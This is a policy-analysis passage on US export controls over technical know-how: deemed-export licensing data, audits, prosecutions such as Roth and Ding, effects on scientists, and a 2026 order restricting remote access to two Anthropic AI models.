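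The rest is inference. A system that did most of a laboratory's research might absorb its unwritten judgement, for example by training on records of thousands of failed experiments. It could then hold crucial details that no person ever wrote down or even noticed, like the short wire in the TEA laser. Someone who stole the weights would get this know-how as well as the laboratory's written knowledge. Neither METR's pilot nor the biology trials tested this. A test would involve giving an outside team a copy of such a system and seeing whether they could reproduce methods that the laboratory had never published.

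Someone who stole a model's weights would still need chips to run it, and might lack the laboratory's data and software. A poorly equipped buyer could therefore end up like Libya, whose centrifuge parts sat largely unused in crates. A buyer that already had chips and good engineers would be closer to North Korea's position, and would not need training visits like those to Kahuta. Visa checks and training licences are based on the assumption that skill travels with people. If a growing share of it travels as weights, those controls will miss more of it, and guarding against copying will matter more, even though older studies suggest that copying is the lesser problem.

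## What the licensing of know-how has caught and what it has cost

A licence requirement for know-how is worth having if it stops harmful transfers, or helps officials find them, without preventing too much useful work or driving away too many people. Nobody has measured that balance directly. The best evidence is the government's licence counts and audits, a small number of cases, and studies of how employers and scientists have reacted.

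### Who applies for a licence

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed 1,457 applications for deemed exports and reexports worldwide, and 39,045 applications for everything else. The totals appear in its *Analysis of U.S. Trade with Taiwan, 2022*, for comparison with the six applications that concerned Taiwanese nationals. From 2018 to 2021, the annual number of deemed-export and reexport applications ranged from 924 to 1,308. The 2022 figures seem to be the latest worldwide ones, since BIS's index of its deemed-export statistics stops at that year and its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives no count of such applications.

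BIS denied three of the 482 deemed-export licence applications for Chinese nationals in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022). Those 482 made up about 40 per cent of all deemed-export applications that year. Over five years BIS handled 26 applications for Taiwanese nationals and denied none.

Companies often don't apply when they expect a refusal, so denial rates this low don't prove that officials approve applications without scrutiny. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS and export lawyers gave this as one reason for the high approval rate on sales to blacklisted Chinese firms, and employers may well do the same when they need licences for foreign staff. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* shows that approval rates also depend on whether they count applications that BIS returns undecided, for example because they are incomplete.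 In fiscal 2023, BIS approved 85 per cent of all applications, returned 13 per cent and denied 2 per cent, according to its *BIS Fiscal Year 2023 Annual Report*. Leaving out the returned ones raises the approval rate to 98 per cent. Approved deemed-export licences also usually come with conditions, which may matter more than the decision itself.

It is harder to explain why there are so few deemed-export applications. The immigration service approved about 440,000 petitions for H-1B workers in fiscal 2022, including renewals, or roughly 300 for every deemed-export application.

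Perhaps the rule covers very little, since most H-1B workers never need unpublished know-how about a listed item and universities mostly work within the research exclusion. Employers may also comply without applying for a licence. A manager can keep a Chinese engineer off a project and give the work to someone with a green card, and this won't appear in the statistics. More worryingly, many employers may not realise that showing a colleague a drawing can be an export.

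A spot check of foreign engineers who have no licence would help show whether the rule covers little or employers don't know about it. In the first case hardly any of the engineers would be using controlled know-how, and in the second many would. Congress's auditors have examined how officials search for such people and twice found the search inadequate.

### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), first audited the deemed-export system in 2002. It examined a year of licensing and what the Commerce Department did to find people who lacked required licences. In fiscal 2001 the department approved 822 applications and rejected three. About 72 per cent of the approvals let nationals of "countries of concern" work with advanced computing, electronics, telecommunications or information security.

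Officials screened thousands of visa applications from people abroad to find unlicensed transfers, and picked out 160 cases for agents to follow up. They did not screen people already in the United States who were changing to a work visa, a group that included many new graduates. They also could not readily say what had happened to the 160 cases. Almost every licence carried security conditions, but staff seldom visited companies to check compliance. GAO advised Commerce to use all the immigration data the government held and to check compliance with licence conditions, starting where the risk was highest.

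In 2004 Commerce's Inspector General recommended widening the deemed export rule. In response, BIS proposed in 2005 to consider a person's country of birth as well as their latest citizenship, and to control "use" technology even when the information covered only one of the six activities in the definition, such as operating a machine. Under the proposal, a Canadian citizen born in Iran might have needed a licence to learn how to run a laboratory instrument. Universities and companies objected in more than 300 comments. BIS dropped the proposal in 2006, and the Commerce Secretary appointed a Deemed Export Advisory Committee to review the whole rule.

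Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms maker Lockheed Martin, chaired the committee, whose members came from industry, universities and the security world. After taking testimony at public meetings around the country, they reported in December 2007 that the rule no longer served its purpose and that the government should replace it. Like Bucy's task force three decades earlier, they wanted a much shorter list of technologies with stricter protection. Outside experts would review the list every year. Companies and universities with good internal controls could qualify as "trusted entities" and share know-how among their staff without separate licences. For everyone else, officials would weigh a person's wider ties to other countries instead of relying on their latest citizenship.

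BIS adopted little of this. In 2008 it created a committee of outside experts on emerging technology, whose successor is still active. It also proposed a licence exception for transfers within approved companies, similar to the trusted-entity idea, but never put it into force. It asked for comments on the list and on the citizenship test, but made few changes to either.

GAO reviewed the controls again in 2011 and found that Commerce had checked about 150 overseas visa applications for possible technology transfers in 2009, down from tens of thousands in 2001. It also found very few licences relative to the number of people from countries of concern who had come to work in high-technology jobs, but could not determine how many of them should have had one. It again told the departments to make better use of immigration records. The export certification on work-visa petitions came into use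 the same month as GAO's report. It probably reduced ignorance of the rules, since a lawyer now has to ask whether a licence is needed for each petition, but it relies on the employer's own answer.

Another GAO review, in 2020, found that some of the nine universities it examined had gaps in their training or had not assessed their own risks. University officials complained that government guidance did not address their circumstances.

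The most recent audit covers licensing in general, but it bears on deemed exports because those licences depend heavily on their conditions. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that officials at other agencies said BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS answered that those conditions were redundant or clashed with its standard terms. The part of BIS that reviews licences had 217 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024, while enforcement grew from 171 to 247.

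The auditors recommended closer scrutiny, while Augustine's committee recommended controlling less. Both agree that BIS has never had enough people to check a rule that applies to so many workplaces, so the committee's shorter list seems more realistic.

### The exemption for chip know-how

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The new licence requirements also covered technology and source code, so under the ordinary deemed-export rule an American chip company would have needed licences for many of its Chinese engineers. The government exempted deemed exports from the new requirements. A company in California could still share the newly restricted know-how with a Chinese employee there without a licence under the new rules, but it needed one to send the same files to China.

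The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) gives the reasons. BIS and the other agencies thought the national security benefit of employing foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese staff would pass on the technology. They expected licensing to slow American companies' innovation. They also trusted companies to guard their own secrets, because a leak could ruin a company as well as lead to a penalty.

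The Inspector General raised the matter in an alert in October 2023 and again in the full audit in September 2024. The auditors took no position on the exemption, but they criticised the government for accepting a risk and then doing nothing in particular to reduce it. BIS relied on companies to limit who saw what, but it had no programme to test whether the limits worked. After the alert BIS invited public comment, and most of the comments supported the exemption. Companies said that licensing would hamper recruitment, force experienced employees off projects and make planning difficult. BIS cited these comments as a reason not to write a plan for reducing the risk, though the auditors pointed out that it had not asked the public about such a plan. In August 2024 BIS agreed to act on the recommendation and said it would do more outreach to the companies concerned.

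The Inspector General was right about this, but fixing the problem need not require a licence. In a separate rule that September, on quantum computing and some advanced chip technology, BIS gave general permission for certain releases to foreign staff and required employers to report on them. Officials can then see where the know-how is without making anyone wait for a decision.

In the same audit, the auditors drew a random sample of 76 of the 17,801 applications that BIS approved for exports to China between 2017 and 2022, and found no approval that broke the rules. They checked whether officers followed the procedure, but did not trace where the technology went afterwards.

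Another part of the October 2022 package changed behaviour within days. It barred American citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, even if their work involved no American goods or technology. The Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American suppliers pulled engineers out of a leading Chinese memory-chip plant. The rule was easy to follow and hard to evade because it applied to known people at known factories, whereas a deemed-export rule has to cover every conversation in which somebody might reveal a controlled detail.

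### How transfers come to light

The BIS report for fiscal 2025 lists 65 criminal convictions, most of them for shipping guns, aircraft parts or electronics. In two cases the report describes the offence mainly as passing on know-how. Yuksel Senbol received 15 months in prison in a case about US Air Force technical data that went to a foreign national. Liming Li, charged under trade-secret law, received a year and a day for stealing trade secrets and exporting technology to China. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, also paid heavy penalties over exports of hardware, software and design technology to a Chinese military university. None of the year's listed settlements concerned a foreign employee's access to technology inside the United States.

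BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks that year, all but 54 of them after shipment. In these checks, officials verify whether a foreign buyer is what it claims to be and is using an item as promised. They can't inspect a conversation this way, so investigators depend on witnesses.

#### John Reece Roth

The best-known prosecution over foreign students' access was that of Roth, a plasma physicist and emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, and it fell under the arms rules (ITAR). He worked on devices that use a layer of electrically charged gas to control airflow over a wing. The US Air Force wanted them for drones and gave a contract to Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small company that grew out of his research. The company paid for work in his laboratory.

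Roth and the company knew that foreigners were not allowed to see some of the data. At first they tried to have an American student handle the controlled part and a Chinese doctoral student, Xin Dai, do the rest. This arrangement broke down as the project went on, and Dai received controlled reports. In 2006 Roth wanted an Iranian student to take over from Dai. The university's export-control officer told him that the project was controlled and warned him about taking material on a lecture tour of China. He took controlled files anyway, and had another document e-mailed to him there through a Chinese professor's account. Federal agents questioned him when he came home.

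At his trial in 2008 Roth argued that the work was still at an early stage and that he had not believed it was controlled, partly because he intended to publish. The jury convicted him of conspiracy, of illegal exports to the students and to China, and of wire fraud. In July 2009 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The company and one of its physicists, Daniel Sherman, had pleaded guilty, and Sherman was sent to prison for 14 months.

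Roth's two main arguments on appeal were that data from a project still testing its ideas could not be data about a weapon, and that the government had to prove he knew the data were on the munitions list. The Sixth Circuit rejected both in January 2011. It held that the government had to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful, and the university officer's warning made that easy to show. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Roth went to prison in January 2012, aged 74.

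The Roth case changed behaviour. University compliance officers have used it in their training ever since, and it is probably one of the best ways to get professors to pay attention to export law. It is weaker evidence that the rules protect anything, because prosecutors did not have to show that China or Iran gained from the data, and the case came to light only because Roth talked to the university about his plans.

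#### Two companies

Settlements over employees' access are usually small. In 2014 the California equipment maker Intevac agreed to pay $115,000. BIS alleged that it had let a Russian engineer at its Santa Clara site see controlled know-how without a licence, and that the access continued after the company realised it needed one. Intevac reported this to BIS itself. Companies that do so can expect a lower penalty, which is sensible because BIS would otherwise be unlikely to hear about such cases.

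Penalties are larger when files cross a border and leave a record. *Export Enforcement Actions See Record Penalties, Tougher Policies*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists a $2.77 million penalty in 2023 for sending controlled aerospace and military blueprints to China. The company, 3D Systems, makes parts to order, and its staff had e-mailed customers' drawings to an office in China to get price quotes. BIS had demanded the company's records in 2017, and the e-mails were in them.

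#### Linwei Ding

The most important recent case about AI know-how was not brought under export law. Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023 he copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips, software and networks Google uses to train AI models. He pasted the contents into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile he took a senior post at one Chinese start-up and founded another. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work.

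Google noticed another upload in December 2023, and Ding told an investigator that he did not want to leave the company. Weeks later Google learned that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. It then searched his account history and found the earlier copying. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with stealing trade secrets and later added economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. His lawyers argued that Google had let thousands of employees see the files and so had not treated them as secrets. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

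Trade-secret law suited the case because prosecutors had to prove that the information was valuable, that Google had protected it and that Ding took it, but did not need to match each file to an entry on the control list or show that a file had reached China. The deemed-export rule would have added little, because Google had given Ding access for his job and, under the October 2022 exemption, needed no licence under the chip rules to show a Chinese employee its chip designs.

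Ding's year of unnoticed copying also gives some support to the Inspector General. BIS was relying on companies' internal controls, and Google, one of the most capable companies in the world, missed the copying until after he had founded a competitor. A licence with conditions might have led Google to restrict his access more tightly. But Google finally caught him by searching its own logs, which a company can do without export law.

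Li's case began similarly, when his former employer noticed him trying to copy files from a company laptop. In most of these cases, the employer or university found the problem. That may be because licensing works and most people obey it. It may also be because cases that nobody at work notices never reach court.

### Delays and hiring

Licensing has slowed. The table combines BIS's annual reports with figures from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*. The first three rows are fiscal years and the last two are calendar years. All five cover every kind of licence, because BIS does not report processing times for deemed exports separately.

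| Year | Applications processed | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 37,895 | 23 |
| 2021 | 41,446 | 26 |
| 2023 | 37,943 | 38 |
| 2024 | not given | 60 |
| 2025 | about 30,500 | 62 |

BIS's average processing times probably understate the delays, because they include only finished applications. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, surveyed members of the US-China Business Council, a lobby for American companies that trade with China. Nearly a third had licences that had been pending for one to two years. Zheng compares these delays with the period before the second Trump administration, but the average had already reached 60 days in 2024. Staff turnover has added to the problem, at nearly 20 per cent among BIS's rule-writers and licensing officers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth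 of its licensing staff*.

On deemed exports, seven of the 20 companies that answered Zheng's question (35 per cent) complained of delays. They described refusals they thought unjustified, trouble recruiting foreign nationals, and research projects they could not staff. These companies are best placed to know, but they have an interest in looser rules, and those with a grievance were more likely to reply. The survey shows that the problem exists but gives almost no indication of its size.

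A licensing delay does more harm to a hire than to a sale. A customer may wait three months for a machine, but an engineer who has another offer will probably accept it. The employer can also start the engineer on uncontrolled work, as many presumably do, but then a skilled person spends the wait doing a job they were not hired for.

Some employers have applied the rules too strictly. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export checks discriminated against immigrants. It had required permanent residents to show a foreign passport before they could start work, although the export rules treat permanent residents as US persons. Honda's aircraft company and the law firm Clifford Chance had already reached similar settlements involving the arms export rules. Employers have reason to be overcautious, because sharing a drawing with the wrong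 person can bring a large penalty, while turning away an applicant usually costs the company nothing. Unclear rules will therefore exclude people they were never meant to cover, most of whom won't find out why.

### Fear among scientists

The larger harms researchers have measured come from investigations. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began asking universities about grant holders who had not disclosed Chinese funding or posts. By 2023, more than a hundred scientists had lost their jobs. In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics for hiding Chinese ties. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. The department ended the campaign in February 2022.

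Two surveys asked scientists how they had reacted. Lee and Li (2021), working with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, surveyed 1,949 scientists at 83 American research universities. Among those of Chinese descent, about half felt considerable fear of government surveillance, and about a fifth had cut short or suspended work with China in the previous three years. Both figures were 12 per cent among the others. Among those who had cut back, 79 per cent of the scientists of Chinese descent cited the China Initiative as a reason to keep their distance, against 27 per cent of the rest. This survey is the more useful of the two because its comparison group shows how much of the retreat from work with China was common to everyone.

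*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent, most of them professors, conducted in the winter of 2021–22. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now avoided applying for them. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars distributed the questionnaire, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and many of those who had thought about leaving may not leave.

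Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions found in 2024 that departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 per cent after the China Initiative began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The investigations cannot account for the whole increase, because Chinese universities were also offering better money and laboratories in those years and the pandemic kept many families apart.

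Publication records give firmer evidence on output. In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) followed more than 113,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared those who had worked with colleagues in China before 2018 and those whose foreign colleagues were elsewhere. After the NIH investigations began, the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially when the measure accounted for citations. The fall was sharper in fields that had relied more on NIH money and Chinese collaborators. The design is good because general disruptions such as the pandemic affected both groups, though travel to China was harder than travel to most places after 2020.

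Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) compared Chinese researchers whose earlier co-authors were American with those whose co-authors were European, and found that the quality of the first group's work fell after the China Initiative started. American science also suffered, and the papers were mostly open research that no export licence covers, though someone who wants to slow Chinese research could count the decline as a success.

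### How much of this is due to export rules?

Export controls probably explain little of the fall in US-China research collaboration after 2018. The deemed-export rule was more than twenty years old by then and did not become stricter that year, so it cannot by itself explain a sudden change. The NIH's inquiries and many of the China Initiative's university cases were about disclosure on grant forms. Export controls did tighten somewhat around 2020, when BIS put several large Chinese universities on the Entity List, which made it harder to send them equipment or unpublished know-how. Cautious universities may also have told professors to avoid those partners, although the rules do not restrict joint fundamental research. None of the studies separates the effect of the listings from that of the fear of prosecution.

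In May 2020 a presidential proclamation barred entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. CSET estimated in 2021 that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start graduate work in science and engineering each year. That is several times the total number of deemed-export applications, only a handful of which were denied. Limits on ordinary work visas can also move jobs abroad. The economist Britta Glennon found that large multinational companies hired about 0.4 people abroad for each H-1B application they lost. Hiring abroad is a harder way round a deemed-export refusal, because the company would also need a licence to give the same know-how to the same engineer in another country.

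The licensing rule seems to impose only a small burden at present, because it applies to few people and officials rarely refuse licences. The burden would grow if governments extended the rule to a field that relies on foreign researchers, such as AI. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Most of the Chinese researchers seem to stay. Matt Sheehan and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025.

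An employer would not need a licence for all of them. A first degree from Beijing does not show a person's present citizenship, and many of those who have stayed must by now be permanent residents or US citizens. The rule would apply mostly to recent graduates and new hires, who can most easily go elsewhere.

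## Is remote use of an AI model an export?

The deemed-export rule deals with colleagues who share a lab or files. An AI company also has customers, sometimes hundreds of millions, who send questions to a model that stays on the company's servers. Until June 2026, the US government had not used export law to decide who could use a model this way.

### The cloud opinions

BIS had long told companies that using a program over a network is not an export. It did so in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies' questions about how the rules apply to them. In 2009 it reasoned that a firm renting out computing capacity does not send its customer any commodity, software or technology, and so provides a service outside the EAR. In 2011 it concluded that the provider was not making deemed exports to its foreign staff, who may come across customers' files while running the network.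 In 2014 it applied the same reasoning to software that customers use remotely without downloading it.

Suppose an engineer in Shanghai wants to use a controlled American program that simulates airflow over a wing. If the owner e-mails the program, even in compiled form, that is an export to China. If the engineer instead logs in to the owner's computer in Virginia, uploads a wing shape and reads the results, the program has not gone anywhere, so the owner has not exported it. The engineer gets much the same benefit either way. (If the owner knew the wing was for a missile, the ban on supporting weapons programmes would still apply.)

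According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), companies have relied widely on the three opinions, which were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026. Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* argues that the opinions follow from the statute, which gives BIS power over the export, reexport and in-country transfer of a "commodity, software or technology" and uses the same terms as earlier laws. On that view, controlling remote access would mean abandoning a settled policy, though supporters of such controls say they would close a loophole.

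### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of two of the company's models, Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. It covered access by any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

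The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its customers were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models at the time.

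Officials acted after researchers at another company, reportedly Amazon, found a way round the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest public account of the government's reasons, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the method, and that it could help someone make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and when it refused, they turned to export controls as a last resort.

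Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had seen the method find only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government had given it no written evidence, and the letter did not explain the concern. Anthropic suspected that no company can yet build a model that resists every such attack, and said that if one narrow flaw were enough to recall a model, almost nobody could release a new one. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

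Outsiders cannot easily judge between these accounts without seeing the demonstration. People who defend computer systems routinely ask models to find and fix flaws in programs, but an attack can begin the same way. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic later said the method had in one case also got the model to write demonstration code, which sounds somewhat more serious than its first statement. Rozenshtein notes, however, that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over its decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and the Defense Secretary publicly welcomed the order. These facts help explain why Anthropic wanted a defined process, though they don't show that the security concern was insincere.

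#### How it ended

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 where it went to organisations on an attached list. His department had first assessed "diversion risks", according to a quotation in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026) quoted him as calling these organisations "certain trusted partners", and Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. But the exemption did not mention Fable, so on its face Anthropic's foreign engineers could work on Mythos again but not on Fable, the model with the reported flaw.

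On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as saying a licence was "no longer required", including for deemed exports. Fable became available again worldwide the next day. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

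In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Conditions on an ordinary licence govern a particular export, whereas Anthropic's commitments covered its conduct in general and extended to models it had not yet built. The government got these commitments in exchange for lifting a requirement whose legality no court had tested. Most companies in that position would probably also have settled.

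### The two authorities in the letter

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of ECRA, the 2018 export control act, and lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows the department to do this by telling a person that an export needs a licence, so it suits a letter to one company. But Congress wrote it for technologies that the government has identified through a review by several departments, with a chance for the public to comment. A court would probably ask whether the government had followed that process for two such new models.

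The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for a specific export when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up serving military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported cyberattack abilities give BIS a factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the firm says that using the provision to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, is unprecedented. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Commerce could reply that a Russian agency might work through an intermediary in Toronto, but that concern is reasonable for only some of the customers there.

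Both provisions let Commerce require a licence only where there is already an export, so neither makes remote use of a model an export.

### What might have been exported

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might have wanted to control: the model's weights, its answers and any use of the running model.

A model's weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. According to the Harvard essay, giving someone access to them is probably a release. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that even this control could backfire by shutting out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw, and that it would in time make it very hard for AI companies to hire foreign talent.

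The answers do reach customers abroad, and some might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a listed item. Rozenshtein thinks controlled technology arguably includes answers that would help with cyberattacks. Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not identify any particular answers, or any listed item that they would help someone make.

That leaves use of the running model, which is what the order stopped. The Harvard essay calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat this as a release, because a customer sends a question, receives text and never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The essay relies partly on BIS's 2016 statement that potential access is not a release. That statement gives limited support, since someone who has used Fable for a month has had more than potential access. The stronger argument is that use counts as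 a release only if it reveals technology, and a page of the model's advice on contract law reveals nothing about how Anthropic built it.

Mayer Brown also sees a difficulty in treating the model itself as the controlled item. The EAR definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, well before anything like Fable existed. Because technology in export law is know-how about some other item, the government would have to name that item, which it did not do in the letter.

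BIS also could not count on a judge to accept a new reading of the law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, though they may give weight to a view that an agency has held consistently, which here would be the view in the cloud opinions. However, courts are often reluctant to second-guess the president's officials on national security.

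#### Copying a model through its answers

The government's best argument may be that a customer can copy much of what a model can do by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has warned repeatedly that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have copied abilities from its models this way.

The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to the deemed-export rule, which excludes object code. It argues that access to a model should not count as a release just because the model could be distilled, since sharing a compiled program does not count as one even though the program could be reverse engineered.

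This exclusion works well for a foreign customer inside the United States, who receives even less than someone given a compiled program. It doesn't apply abroad, so a customer in Toronto has to rely on the cloud opinions and on the fact that only the answers crossed the border.

The analogy also fits an ordinary customer better than a laboratory that collects answers in bulk. Such a laboratory ends up with a working substitute for the original model, which is the kind of result export controls exist to prevent. But it has to ask a very large number of questions, so the risk would justify limits on heavy use and checks on who is behind it. The risk is a much weaker reason to require a licence before a Canadian can ask one question. The flaw that set off the June order concerned cyberattacks, not copying.

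#### Two objections about information

The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published information, since so many people were already using Fable. This seems doubtful, because the exclusion covers software that the public can obtain and pass on, and Anthropic's customers could use Fable but not get a copy of it. The argument is stronger for an answer that a customer has posted on a public website.

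The other objection comes from sanctions law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency, but the Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. Fable and its answers arguably qualify too. However, Lutnick cited ECRA, which has no such exception, so the objection would matter mainly if the government fell back on emergency powers.

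The US government has some reason to consider using emergency economic powers to restrict remote access to AI models, because the Treasury already uses them to restrict certain cloud services to Russia. According to the Harvard essay, this would be on even shakier legal ground than using export law. The Berman Amendment is one obstacle. Another is that the closest executive order, on foreign threats to information technology, targets imports and foreign adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

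Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government overall. In the June article, Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face and accepts that Commerce might justify the breadth of a blanket ban as a precaution if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. But Commerce would still need to show that remote use is an export, which Rozenshtein thinks is far from clear. The government's case therefore looks strongest for employees who handle the weights and weakest for ordinary customers, whom the order mainly affected.

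### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its platform depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. Legion asked the federal court in Washington to set the order aside, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claims that the order exceeded both ECRA and the emergency powers act, and breached the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the claim that officials exceeded their powers has a better chance of being heard.

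No court appears to have ruled on the order. Lutnick withdrew it a week after the suit began, so the government could argue that the case was moot, meaning a judge had nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that Lutnick had expressly kept the right to do the same thing again.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend ECRA so that BIS could control remote access to an item as well as its export, reexport and transfer (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Its definition of remote access covers a foreign person's access, over a network such as the internet, to an item under US jurisdiction (Congress Docket, *Remote Access Security Act*). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate sent it to its banking committee and does not appear to have voted on it since.

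The bill's supporters were thinking mainly of chips. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a briefing from an AI policy think tank, estimates that rented computing could raise China's supply by at least 60 per cent in 2026, even though every company involved was following the export rules. But the bill covers items in general, and a model on a server is software, so the act would probably give BIS the authority it lacked, or at least did not clearly have, when it restricted Fable. BIS would still have to write regulations to use that authority.

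Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access, since the House would otherwise have had little need for it. The bill is only modest evidence of this, because courts give little weight to bills that have not become law. Its purpose is also disputed. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes it as aiming to clarify that some remote access already falls within BIS's authority, while Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says it would expand that authority.

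### A process for the next model

The June order responded to one report about one company. Ten days earlier, on 2 June, an executive order had begun a more regular approach by creating a voluntary way for AI companies to work with the government before releasing advanced models. On 26 June, the day of the partial release, another developer said it had shown the government its new models in advance. At the government's request, it was giving them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step until there was a "repeatable process" for later releases.

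No published rule seems to set out such a process yet. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit group has sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for the most advanced models. Voluntary cooperation is hard to assess from outside, and since June every developer has known what the government may do if a company declines.

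Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write the framework, with real standards and a defined procedure. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something similar, a government power to block models that outside assessors find too dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Mayer Brown suggests a quicker route within export law. BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and list them in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that do not yet have a permanent entry. Every developer would then know the threshold. But a listing would not by itself make remote use an export, so the main legal problem would remain.

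### Controlling the chips instead

In November 2026 BIS restricted remote access through controls on the chips, which are goods and clearly cross borders, so it did not have to call remote access an export.

US rules already required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China or to Chinese companies elsewhere. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that this included those companies' foreign subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, 2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, had made screening against unauthorised remote access a condition of certain chip licences. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a third-country data centre that had bought them lawfully.

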